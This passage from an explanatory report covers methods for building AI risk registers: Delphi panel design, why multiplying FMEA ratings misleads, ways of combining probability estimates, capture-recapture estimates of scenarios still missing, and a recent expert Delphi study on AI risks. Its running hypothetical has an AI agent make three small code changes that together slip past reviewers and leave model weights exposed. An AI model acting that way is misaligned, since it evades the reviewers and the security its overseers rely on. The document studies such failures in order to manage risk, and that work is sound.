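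A scenario's novelty score should determine only whether it needs its own entry. A high score shouldn't raise the scenario's priority, because being new doesn't make a danger worse.

The number of points on a scale can also affect how much consensus a panel reaches. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* cites a comparison in which a nine-point scale produced the most consensus and a five-point scale with a 75% cut-off produced the least. Some of the agreement a panel reports may therefore come from the design of its questionnaire. The same review cites a recommendation to include a "no opinion" option and a comment box. Both would help here, because otherwise a guess of 1% from somebody who knows nothing about backups counts as much as an informed 1%.

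Scoring 60 scenarios on four scales takes each panellist 240 answers per round, and few would do that carefully three times. Rowe and Wright suggest 5 to 20 experts for a Delphi panel, and the two experiments they cite on panel size found no clear difference in accuracy between panels of 3 and 11. A facilitator with 30 panellists could therefore have 12 people score each scenario, so that each panellist scores 24 scenarios. The person who proposed a scenario should be among the 12 who score it.

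### Why multiplying the ratings misleads

FMEA teams usually combine their ratings by multiplication. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, and the product is its risk priority number. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, a 2005 article, calls the method "seriously flawed". Three invented failures show why:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
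|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies the model weights | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| A chatbot gives customers the wrong opening hours | 2 | 10 | 4 | 80 |
| A nightly software test stops running | 3 | 7 | 5 | 105 |

The theft ties with the wrong opening hours and ranks below the software test. Raising the theft's occurrence rating by one point would increase its product to 120 and move it to first place.

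*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) attributes the problem partly to treating ranks as quantities. A rating of 3 is higher than a rating of 2, but not necessarily 1.5 times as high. If each step in the occurrence rating represents a tenfold increase in likelihood, moving from 2 to 3 still raises the product by only 50%. The products are also unevenly spaced. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products, with none between 900 and 1,000.

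Engineers have proposed several replacements. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, rank failures without first converting verbal ratings into numbers. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a handbook from the American and German car industries now has users look up the three ratings together in a table, so that low ratings on the other two scales can't cancel a high severity. The UK's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues describe, plots likelihood against impact on a grid, so readers can see both.

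Multiplying probability by loss is fine when both are real quantities. For example, a 2% chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $10 million. Even then, the register should show the probability and the loss separately, since a company might survive fifty losses of $10 million over fifty years but not one of $500 million.

### What goes back to the panel

Consider the backup scenario, in which an AI agent's three small code changes, each harmless by itself, leave the model weights on an unprotected server. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that five panellists put its likelihood over the next year at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 30%. The panellist who answered 1% might then receive this:

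- Her own score: 1%.
- The panel's scores: a median of 2%, with the middle half of the answers between 1% and 5%.
- A reason for a lower score: reviewers would notice that the agent had turned off encryption.
- A reason for a higher score: three related changes almost never reach the same reviewer.

The usual Delphi summary, the median and the middle half of the answers, leaves out the 30% here. The facilitator should add the lowest and highest answers, or list all five. She should also edit the reasons before sharing them, since the remark about reviewers probably comes from somebody who works there.

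Many facilitators leave the experts' reasons out of the feedback. In one review that *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* summarises, 58% of the studies that described their feedback gave only statistics, 40% statistics and written comments, and 2% only comments. In another review, 9% of the studies gave the experts no feedback.

### Whether the rounds make answers more accurate

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments on the accuracy of Delphi panels. The panels did better than simple averages of separate answers in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

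The count of twelve to two is weaker evidence than it looks. Only five of the twelve studies reported significant increases in accuracy from round to round, and two of those may have used the same data. The other seven favoured Delphi more often than not, or only under certain conditions. In one of them, panels got better at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would happen, which is what a risk panel mostly has to judge. In another, accuracy rose on questions within the panellists' field and fell on questions outside it. The count also doesn't measure how large the improvements were.

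Many of the experimenters asked students trivia questions and left out the reasons behind the answers, so the results apply only loosely to experts who argue about AI. The results still support running a second round rather than stopping at the first, and using Delphi rather than a meeting. They don't show that a panel's figure for an unprecedented event is reliable. Goodwin and Wright conclude that every forecasting method they examined, including Delphi, has fundamental weaknesses in forecasting rare events.

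Some of the benefit may come simply from answering twice. MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, in *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, asked patients and health professionals why they had changed their scores. Of the 110 who explained, 51% mentioned having had time to reflect and 33% mentioned other people's scores. People may not know or like to admit what influenced them, so other people's scores could have influenced more than 33%.

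### Statistics, reasons and other groups' scores

Early experiments found little benefit from feedback made up of averages. In two that Rowe and Wright cite, panels that received feedback did no better than people who answered again without it, and sometimes did worse. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, compared types of feedback on 20 general-knowledge questions. Telling people where their own answer fell in the group's range did not improve on giving them the median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles made answers more accurate, and more people changed their minds.

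A risk panel can use facts in the same way. Between rounds, the company's auditor could find out how often related changes reach the same reviewer, and the facilitator could send the answer to everyone. A fact like this may help the panel more than another round of opinions.

In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright compared people who received averages, people who received reasons and people who received nothing. Accuracy improved most among those who received reasons. They changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) describes a later experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl with more favorable results for averages, in which both kinds of feedback worked better than none.

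*The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* (Meijering and Tobi, 2016) describes an experiment within a real Delphi study. Some experts received only reasons as feedback, and others received reasons with summary statistics. The two groups changed their opinions to a similar degree, but more experts dropped out of the group that saw statistics. In one part of the questionnaire, agreement fell among those who saw only reasons. Lower agreement would be a failure if the aim were consensus, but it may be a good sign in a search for omitted scenarios, because people who read an argument without seeing how few support it can judge it by its content. The experiment can't show whether the disagreeing experts were more accurate, because nobody knew the right answers. In the third round, the experts preferred to receive both reasons and statistics.

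Other trials have tested whose scores to show. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) reports on panels choosing which outcomes surgical studies should always measure, or what surgeons should always tell patients. Patients and health professionals rated each item from 1 to 9. Before the second round, some saw only their own group's scores and others saw both groups' scores separately.

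Seeing scores from both patients and professionals didn't make people change their ratings more often or by more, but it did affect which items made the final list. Between 3% and 22% of items made the list under one kind of feedback but not the other. Patients and professionals also agreed on more items when they saw both groups' scores (74–94%, compared with 65–82%).

MacLennan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 79 outcomes for prostate cancer and added a version that pooled everyone's scores. They found no meaningful difference, probably because patients and professionals had agreed on most items from the start. Separate feedback therefore seems to matter more when groups disagree, as engineers and fraud victims on an AI panel probably will.

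A pooled average also hides differences between groups and depends on how many people each group has, according to *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing outcomes for medical trials. If 20 AI researchers and 5 system operators score a scenario about operators' shortcuts, the pooled median will mostly reflect the researchers' scores. The facilitator should show each group's median separately, unless a group is so small that this would reveal one person's answer.

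### When only one panellist sees the danger

Experts' scores usually move closer together from round to round. This helps when people who are far from the truth move towards it, and most lone outliers are probably wrong. But a search for omitted scenarios depends on the few outliers who are right, and the average score doesn't show who they are.

Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to conform. Panellists may mistake a colleague's confidence for expertise, and consensus can make the result less accurate if the minority is right. Bolger and Wright also report that people usually give too little weight to others' opinions. Both tendencies work against the insider who answered 30%. The other four may barely change their answers after reading her reason, while she may feel pressure to change hers because she can see that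 everybody disagrees with her.

*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes an experiment in which anonymous participants saw only a summary of the group's answers. The participants still influenced one another substantially, even on questions of pure logic, and the groups did badly on tricky questions. Predicting emergent misalignment was a tricky question in this sense, because most researchers found the correct answer implausible.

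In the experiment reported in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), 252 people made ten short-term forecasts. They then saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, and two-thirds of those answers always contradicted their own. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were more likely to switch sides, while initial confidence made no difference. An open-minded engineer with a correct minority view might therefore be among the first to give it up. The number of other answers people saw didn't affect whether their changes made them more accurate, which is another reason not to have the whole panel score every scenario.

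Facilitators' rules for keeping items can also eliminate a minority view. Brookes and colleagues kept an item after the first round only if at least 50% of a group rated it 7 or higher and fewer than 15% rated it 3 or lower. The threshold for the final list was 70%. In their study of bowel cancer surgery, 47 of the 93 items did not meet the first-round rule in either group and were dropped. These rules make sense for choosing what every surgical study must measure. On a panel of 12, however, a scenario that only one person considered severe would have 8% support and would be dropped before the other panelists read her reasons.

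### Ways to protect disagreement

*The Delphi Technique*, a 1975 collection co-edited by Murray Turoff, describes the policy Delphi, a version of the method he designed to draw out the strongest opposing views on a question instead of a consensus. A facilitator using it for scoring would ask for the best case that the backup scenario will happen and the best case that it won't, then circulate both and ask which step the two sides disagree about. Knowing where they disagree helps an engineer who has to investigate the dispute. But this method doesn't rank 60 scenarios, and it gives panellists much more to read. A sensible compromise is to use it only for scenarios whose first-round scores differ widely.

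Sometimes nobody on the panel holds the unpopular view strongly enough to argue for it. Goodwin and Wright suggest combining Delphi with devil's advocacy, in which somebody attacks the prevailing opinion, or with dialectical inquiry, in which people build a second case on opposite assumptions and compare the two. The facilitator could ask two panellists to write the strongest case for a scenario that everybody else scored near zero. She should label it as an exercise, or readers may think its writers believe it. A half-hearted case could also make a real danger seem less plausible.

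The facilitator could also send only reasons after the first round and add the statistics after the second, so that panellists judge each argument before they learn how unpopular it is. No trial has tested this order.

The facilitator also has to decide when to stop. Rowe and Wright recommend stopping when answers are stable, and warn against adding rounds to force agreement when people have good reasons to disagree. They think three rounds of scoring are usually enough. In one experiment accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and in another it rose until the fourth and then levelled off. Panellists also drop out after each round, and those tired of being outvoted might leave first.

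A workable test is to stop the rounds when fewer than about 15% of the panellists change a score by more than one point. The five answers on the backup scenario could pass this test and still range from 0.5% to 30%. Managers who have paid for a panel may not like it to end in disagreement, but they would learn less from a narrow range that the facilitator got by wearing people down.

The most direct protection is a rule that one well-argued severe rating keeps a scenario on the list, however low the other scores are. The panellist who gives that rating must describe the whole chain from cause to harm and say what the company could check. Two specialists who didn't score the scenario then look for a step that can't happen, and at least one of them must come from outside the company. They can reject the scenario if a verified fact rules out a step, such as the backup tool having no access to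 the server involved, but not because they find it unlikely.

This rule will let in false alarms. If 15 of the 60 scenarios survive only because of it, and each takes two specialists half a day to check, the checks will take 15 working days of specialist time. That is worth spending to catch harms as large as the theft of a model's weights. A panellist could also use the rule to keep a scenario that promotes her own research. The facilitator can limit this by allowing each person to rescue at most two scenarios.

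### Turning five probabilities into one

The facilitator still needs a likelihood for the register. Three common ways of combining the five answers give quite different figures:

| Method | Result | If the 30% were 60% | If the 0.5% were 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.7% | 13.7% | 7.6% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | 3.7% | 1.2% |

For the last of these, the facilitator converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 30% becomes 0.43. She multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and gets about 0.030. She then converts this back into a probability by dividing it by one plus itself, which gives 2.9%.

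The choice can decide whether the company acts. Suppose the theft would cost $1 billion and a safeguard that prevents it costs $50 million a year. The expected yearly loss is $77 million using the mean, $29 million using the geometric mean of odds and $20 million using the median, so the safeguard is worth buying only if the company uses the mean.

The mean is suitable when any one of the five might be right and nobody can tell which. It gives the insider a lot of influence, because her 30% contributes 6 of the 7.7 percentage points. That influence is useful if she knows something the others don't, but harmful if she misread the question.

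The median protects the result from mistakes and from panellists who exaggerate on purpose. Rowe and Wright suggest using the median, or a mean that leaves out the extremes, when a few answers lie far from the rest. Here, the mean without the highest and lowest answers is 2.7%. The median's drawback is that it would stay at 2% even if the insider were certain the theft would happen.

The geometric mean of odds works with ratios, so it treats the step from 0.5% to 5% as large, which is appropriate for rare events. But it is very sensitive to answers near zero. A single answer of 0.005% instead of 0.5% cuts the result by more than half, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero. The facilitator would need to set a minimum answer, such as 0.01%, before the panel starts.

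For most scenarios, the register should give the median along with the full range. The mean is a better guide for deciding whether to investigate, since looking into a false alarm usually does much less harm than missing a real danger. The facilitator should choose the rule before she sees any scores, or she could pick whichever gives the answer her client prefers.

Often, though, the panellists disagree about a fact, so no average of their estimates is right. The insider may know that the company sends each change to whichever engineer is free, while the other four assume that one person reviews all the agent's changes for a task. The facilitator can ask all five for a probability under each arrangement. They might agree on roughly 1% if one person sees all three changes and 25% if nobody does. The company can then find out which arrangement it has and use the corresponding figure.

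### Weighting experts by their record

All of these methods give panellists equal weight. Cooke's classical model instead weights them by their results on test questions. The typical panel has about 11 experts and 14 test questions from their field (Cooke, 2025, *Wisdom or Madness*).

For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. If she judges her own uncertainty well, the truth will fall outside her range on about 1 or 2 of the 14 questions. If it falls outside on 7, she is badly overconfident, and her answers to the real questions will count for little or nothing. The model also gives more weight to experts with narrower ranges, so she can't get a high weight by making hers very wide.

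Cooke has data from 107 panels, and he and his colleagues used 49 of them to compare ways of combining experts' answers. They measured each error as a multiple of the true value. When they combined the experts' full ranges and took the median of the result, the average error was 2.2 with performance weights and 3.8 with equal weights. When they averaged the experts' middle figures instead, it was 1,472. A few enormous errors account for most of that last figure, and they can occur because quantities such as the volume of a volcanic eruption have no upper limit. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a risk panel that averages them won't make errors anywhere near that large. Cooke invented performance weighting, which had the lowest average error, but he tested it against known answers.

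He also found that agreement among experts didn't predict how well a panel performed. Experts whose ranges succeeded and failed on the same questions as their colleagues' tended to be more accurate on panels that were accurate overall, and less accurate on panels that weren't. A facilitator can therefore learn little from agreement unless she already knows how good the panel is.

Finding suitable test questions is hard for AI failures that have never happened, because the questions should resemble the real ones, which have no known answers. Waiting for results doesn't help much either. Suppose a panellist gives each of 14 independent scenarios a 1% chance of happening within a year. If she is right, there is an 87% chance that none will happen. If the true figure is 3% each, there is still a 65% chance that none will. A year with no failures would therefore be weak evidence that 1% was a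 better estimate than 3%.

The facilitator can instead use questions whose answers will be known soon. For example, she could ask how many of 200 deliberately flawed code changes the checking model will pass next month, or what share of changes engineers will approve in under a minute. These events are close to the steps in the backup scenario, and the company can measure them. But an expert who predicts next month's error rate well may be no better than her colleagues at judging whether a thief will exploit the errors.

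Experts' ratings of their own competence are a poor substitute for scores on test questions. Rowe and Wright report that self-ratings had some validity in two studies and no relationship to real expertise in several others. They recommend weighting experts equally unless the organisers have good evidence of who performs best. A risk panel could use equal weights for whole scenarios and performance weights only for steps that resemble the test questions. Panellists with low weights should always be able to rescue a scenario from being dropped, because someone can be bad at estimating probabilities and still know how the company assigns its reviewers.

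### Which scenarios enter the register

The organisers should publish the rule for new entries before scoring begins. It could run as follows:

1. The scenario is new. The planned response to an existing entry would not stop it at the same point in the chain.
2. Enter it if the panel's median likelihood and severity together exceed the level of risk that the company has said it will accept.
3. Enter it as disputed if they do not, but one panellist has rated it severe and the two specialists have found no impossible step.
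4. Keep every other scenario in an archive, with its scores and reasons, so that a later panel can reconsider it.

A disputed entry gets an owner and a deadline like any other. The owner usually starts by checking a fact, which takes less work than building a safeguard. The entry for the backup scenario might list a likelihood of 2% a year with a range of 0.5% to 30%, the best argument on each side, and the head of security as owner. She would have 30 days to find out how often related changes reach the same reviewer.

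The owner may close a disputed entry when somebody has shown that a step in the chain cannot happen, or when a test has confirmed that a new safeguard blocks that step. A low score from another panel is not enough, because low scores made the entry disputed.

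## Estimating how many scenarios are still missing

A panel that has found 60 scenarios missing from the register can't tell from that number whether five or five hundred remain. The overlap between panellists' answers is a better clue. If most of the scenarios each came from several panellists independently, the panel has probably found most of what people like its members can find. If most came from only one person each, another panellist would probably have added more.

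Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, with a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second batch, the more fish the lake must hold. *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* (Kornish and Ulrich, 2011) applies the method to ideas for new products, and reports that Laplace used the idea to estimate the population of France in 1802. *Use of the capture-recapture technique* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) applies it to literature searches, where the overlap between two searches suggests how much both missed.

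### Two separate panels

Suppose two panels work independently. The first finds 40 omitted scenarios and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The second panel has found 12 of the first panel's 40, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding everything else, its 30 scenarios are 30% of the total, and the total is 100. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

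Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of scenarios on both. Together the panels have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different scenarios out of an estimated 100, which leaves an estimated 42 unseen. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 matches. A 95% interval for the total runs from about 65 to 130, so between about 7 and 72 scenarios are unseen.

The two hospital teams that studied antibiotics each listed 50 failures, 17 of them in common. By the same formula, there were about 147 failures to find, and the teams together missed about 44% of them. As a crude check, 9 of the trust's 22 relevant incident reports (41%) described failures on neither list. The close match is partly luck, because most of those nine reports concerned missed doses.

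*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) applied the formula to the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. Halfway through the assessment, the lists had 46 and 40 hazards, with 22 in common, and the estimated total was about 84. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common, and the estimate had fallen to 47, one more than the two lists contained between them.

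That may not mean the search was nearing completion, because the ministry had meanwhile dropped some optional features. Without the hazards of those features, the halfway estimate would have been about 68. A different auditor also matched the hazards the second time, perhaps more generously. Apart from the estimate, the comparison showed that one contractor had overlooked excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, and the ministry told the winner about some of its possible omissions.

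### One panel of twenty

Most organisers will have only one panel, but they can treat each panellist's list as a separate sample. Suppose 20 panellists name 60 different omitted scenarios, with 120 mentions in total. Thirty of the scenarios came from one panellist each, 12 from two, and 18 from three or more.

The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimator that needs only the 30, the 12 and the number of panellists. If every scenario were equally easy to think of, the numbers that nobody, one person and two people named would follow a fixed pattern, and anyone who knew the last two could work out the first:

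Unseen = (19 ÷ 20) × 30² ÷ (2 × 12) ≈ 36

Adding the 60 scenarios already found gives a total of about 96. Some scenarios are harder to think of than others, which tends to make the formula's estimate too low, so statisticians treat it as a lower bound. The estimate is still subject to chance, with a 95% interval from about 74 to 149.

The Good–Turing estimate instead gives the probability that the next mention will be new. I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025). If any one of the 120 mentions had arrived last, it would have been new only if nobody else had named that scenario, which is true of 30 mentions. The estimate is therefore 30 ÷ 120, so about one in four further mentions would be new. A 21st panellist who made six mentions, the panel's average, would add one or two scenarios.

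*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a mathematical bound on this estimate's error. For 120 independent mentions, the bound is 47 percentage points at 95% confidence, too wide to be of much practical use. The usual approximation gives a margin of about 11 points, so a panel that produces 120 mentions can distinguish 25% from 5% but not from 20%.

### Tests on documents with known faults

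Nobody can check these estimates against the true number of AI failure scenarios. Software engineers can come closer to such a check by giving inspectors a document whose faults the engineers already know.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested six estimators on eight sets of inspection results for requirements documents, such as the specification for a cash machine. Each document contained 15 to 29 known faults, and six to eight software professionals at NASA had read it separately. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two to six from these readers, then compared each estimator's results with the known number of faults.

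The estimates were generally too low. With two inspectors, three of the estimators had median errors of −36%, −45% and −52%. With three inspectors, the same estimators were still 28% to 34% too low. With four or more inspectors, estimators that allow some faults to be harder to find than others gave the best results. Chao's estimators had median errors closest to zero, but their estimates were sometimes far too high, including one for a team of three that was 15 times the true number. The version that uses the numbers of faults found once and twice also fails if no fault was found exactly twice.

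Briand and colleagues therefore recommend the jackknife estimator instead, especially for four inspectors. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations made the same choice. In its simplest form, the jackknife adds nearly one unseen scenario for each scenario named once, which gives about 89 for the panel of 20. If the two methods gave widely different estimates, the facilitator should trust neither very much.

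Briand and colleagues tried correcting estimates for small teams by adding the number that the method usually misses. This improved the average estimate, but estimates for some documents remained far too low, and others that had been fairly good became much too high.

Other tests also found underestimates, though less consistently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute their underestimates to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* used faults that students had made naturally while writing requirements. Its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but they still helped in deciding whether to inspect again.

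These inspectors all read the same short document. AI panellists have to imagine events that no document describes, and they differ much more in what they know, so their estimates are probably less reliable.

### Panellists who think alike, and panellists who don't

Shared training makes a list look more complete than it is. Suppose 100 scenarios have been omitted, 50 familiar from the research literature and 50 obscure. Two panels each find 70% of the familiar ones and 10% of the obscure ones, which is 40 scenarios each. They will have about 25 in common, nearly all familiar. The formula gives an estimated total of 40 × 40 ÷ 25 = 64. The panels have found 55 between them, so only nine seem to be missing, when 45 actually are.

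The two panels in this example never communicated. Their lists overlapped so much only because both panels found the same scenarios easy to think of. If panellists discuss the question first, their lists will overlap even more.

Specialisation inflates the estimate. If the first panel consisted of security engineers and the second of fraud investigators, they might have only 3 scenarios in common instead of 12, and the estimate would rise from 100 to 400. The facilitator can cause the same problem by giving guidewords to some panellists and fault trees to others. She should therefore base the estimate on answers to a prompt that everybody received, such as the premortem, and use only what panellists wrote before they saw the register. She also needs to know which answers came from the same person, so she can accept pseudonyms but must exclude reports from a fully anonymous channel from the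 count.

### How merging changes the estimate

The facilitator's decisions about duplicates can affect the estimate more than her choice of formula. She might miss five duplicates, so that five scenarios named twice are counted as ten named once, or she might wrongly merge ten different scenarios, each named once, into five named twice.

| | Scenarios | Named once | Named twice | Chao estimate | Chance that the next mention is new |
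|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct merging | 60 | 30 | 12 | 96 | 25% |
| Five duplicates missed | 65 | 40 | 7 | 174 | 33% |
| Five wrong merges | 55 | 20 | 17 | 66 | 17% |

Biologists have the same problem when they misidentify an animal and record an individual that doesn't exist. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares false matches in computer searches to these "ghost individuals".

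Kornish and Ulrich show how much the estimate can depend on what counts as a duplicate. They analyzed 290 product ideas from 58 students who had worked separately. When they counted only near-identical ideas as duplicates, they estimated that such students could produce 2,115 different ideas (interval 1,333 to 3,333). The estimate fell to 225 when they treated ideas that met the same specific need as duplicates, and to 103 when they used broad categories such as travel.

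These figures count different things, so none of them is wrong. An estimate for a risk panel likewise means little without the rule used to merge scenarios. When it is unclear whether two scenarios are the same, the register should keep both, but this inflates the estimate. The facilitator should therefore calculate the estimate twice, once with the doubtful pairs merged and once with them separate, and report both results.

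### Scenarios that never enter the estimate

All these methods estimate what more people of the same kind would find if asked in the same way. Kornish and Ulrich point out that schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would produce quite different ideas for surgical instruments. If a panel of schoolchildren kept repeating the same ideas, the estimated number of missing ideas could fall almost to zero, even if the panel had missed every idea that requires a surgeon's knowledge.

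If no such panellist could think of a scenario, it has no chance of appearing, and the overlap cannot reveal that it is missing. *HypoSpace* (2025), which tests whether language models can list all the explanations that fit some evidence, describes the same limit. The models kept returning to the same few valid explanations, and a given prompt may never produce some of the others, however often it is repeated.

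The estimate also misses any concern that everybody withholds. If everyone at the invented company who knows about the unread code keeps quiet, the panel's numbers are the same as if the problem did not exist. The survey in which staff roll a die before answering is better at detecting widespread silence.

### What to use the figure for

The estimate can help organisers decide when to stop. By extending Chao's calculation, they can predict that 20 more panellists of the same kind would find about 20 more scenarios, compared with the 60 that the first 20 found. If finding even one new scenario could prevent the theft of a model's weights, the extra panellists are probably worth paying for. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses similar estimates to predict the total number of bugs while a crowd of testers is still reporting them.

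Formal stopping rules are recent. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that ecologists often stop when the curve of new discoveries flattens or an estimate of completeness passes a fixed threshold. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (2026) proposes stopping once every unseen item is very probably rarer than a chosen level. By that standard, a panel of twenty can rule out only fairly common omissions, since a scenario that 14% of such experts would name has a 5% chance of being missed by all twenty. Rarity is also a poor guide to importance, because the worst danger may be one that only one expert in a hundred would think of.

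A better use of the estimate is to test whether the panel needs a different kind of expert. The same calculation predicts that five more people like the first 20 would add about seven scenarios. If the organisers invite five fraud investigators instead and get 20 new scenarios, the first panel lacked a whole area of knowledge, and its estimate of 96 was far too low. If the investigators add only two or three, the organisers might try another specialism.

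Organisers can also compare prompts by randomly assigning one to each half of the panel. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) compared prompts for generating product ideas for students with GPT-4, which is now an old model. They estimated that a basic prompt could yield about 3,700 different ideas, and a prompt that broke the task into steps about 4,700. They stress that such figures show how many ideas a particular technique can reach, not how many exist.

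For the same reason, no estimate can show that a register is complete. A company that has found 60 of an estimated 96 scenarios could tell a regulator that more people recruited and questioned in the same way would probably find at least another 36, and describe the people it consulted. It shouldn't say that it has found 62% of its risks.

### Checking old lists against later incidents

Later incidents provide evidence that doesn't depend on what panellists can imagine. If an organisation keeps a dated copy of each list, someone can check how many of those incidents were already on it. Caseley and colleagues describe an early version of this test, in which Suokas measured the share of hazards in accident reports that a method had identified. HAZOP, the guideword method, had identified 71%.

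*Ten Years On* revisits the 15 issues identified in a 2009 global scan for little-known developments that might greatly affect biodiversity. It reports that five issues, including microplastic pollution, had widespread effects within the decade. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged.

Eleven out of 15 is a respectable result, but the scan's own organisers judged it, and nobody knows how many of 15 other plausible issues would have grown just as much. The review also started from the list, so it shows only how many of the chosen issues mattered. To find important issues that the scan missed, a reviewer would have to start from what happened and check it against the list.

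Companies with shares on US exchanges must publish dated filings that disclose risks that matter to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) starts from 1,901 real incidents involving AI and checks whether the company responsible had already disclosed that type of risk, as classified by the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. In 55% of cases, the company had not disclosed it, and most of those companies still didn't do so in their next filing.

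Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to things like the news media and democratic processes. For instance, Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

These filings are a weak substitute for risk registers, because a company may know about a danger and leave it out as unimportant to investors. The test is also lenient, because it counts a filing as a match if it names the right type of risk, even if it does not describe how the failure would happen. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. Requiring matches to whole scenarios would produce far more omissions.

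A risk panel could set up a stricter test in advance:

1. Save a dated copy of the register and of the panel's full list, including the scenarios that scored too low to enter.
2. Write down what will count as a match. The rule for merging scenarios will do.
3. Each year, collect incidents and near misses from the company and its competitors.
4. Have somebody outside the panel compare them with the lists.
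5. For each miss, record whether the category, the pathway or the interaction was absent, or whether somebody had known and kept quiet.

The full list matters because it shows which scenarios the panel found and then dropped. Those scenarios point to a fault in the scoring, and adding panellists would not fix it.

Results will accumulate slowly. If six of the first ten incidents were on the list, the true share could be from about 26% to 88%. Public incident records are also uneven. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, reports that its counts depend on who publishes, and one research site supplied its largest block of records.

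A good register also tends to look bad in this test. If the company prevents the scenarios on its list, most of its remaining incidents will be ones that were not on the list. Incidents at competitors that didn't have the list are therefore a fairer test, if their systems are similar to the company's.

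## Panels on AI risk so far, with human experts and with language models

A panel can find an omitted scenario only if its organisers let experts add to the list and keep additions that only one person suggested. The organisers of the recent panels described here mostly wanted to score dangers already written down.

### The MIT–Queensland study

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025 and published it in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Each expert had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to the field. The panel included professors, government policymakers and, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, risk practitioners from banks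 and other large firms. Only 9 of the 227 who gave their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company.

Panellists rated the risks on which they said they had expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual and once assuming it makes "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

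Before revising their answers, panellists saw charts of the panel's ratings, along with other people's comments without names. The researchers say they collected answers anonymously, but their survey filled in each panellist's earlier answers when she opened the next round, so it must have kept a link between panellists and their answers. The answers therefore seem to have been anonymous to other panellists, but not necessarily to the researchers. Many panellists are named as co-authors, though the comments are unnamed.

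With business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. These were the five with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
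| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The severity scores are too close to rank these five. The researchers also warn that the percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

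The percentages may also be so high because of how some panellists read the threshold for a catastrophe. In their comments, they spread the $100 billion over five years, which makes $20 billion a year, and argued that AI-assisted fraud and cybercrime already cost more than that. A panellist who pictured a single terrible event would have given a much lower percentage. The scale also had no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one panellist asked where to put them.

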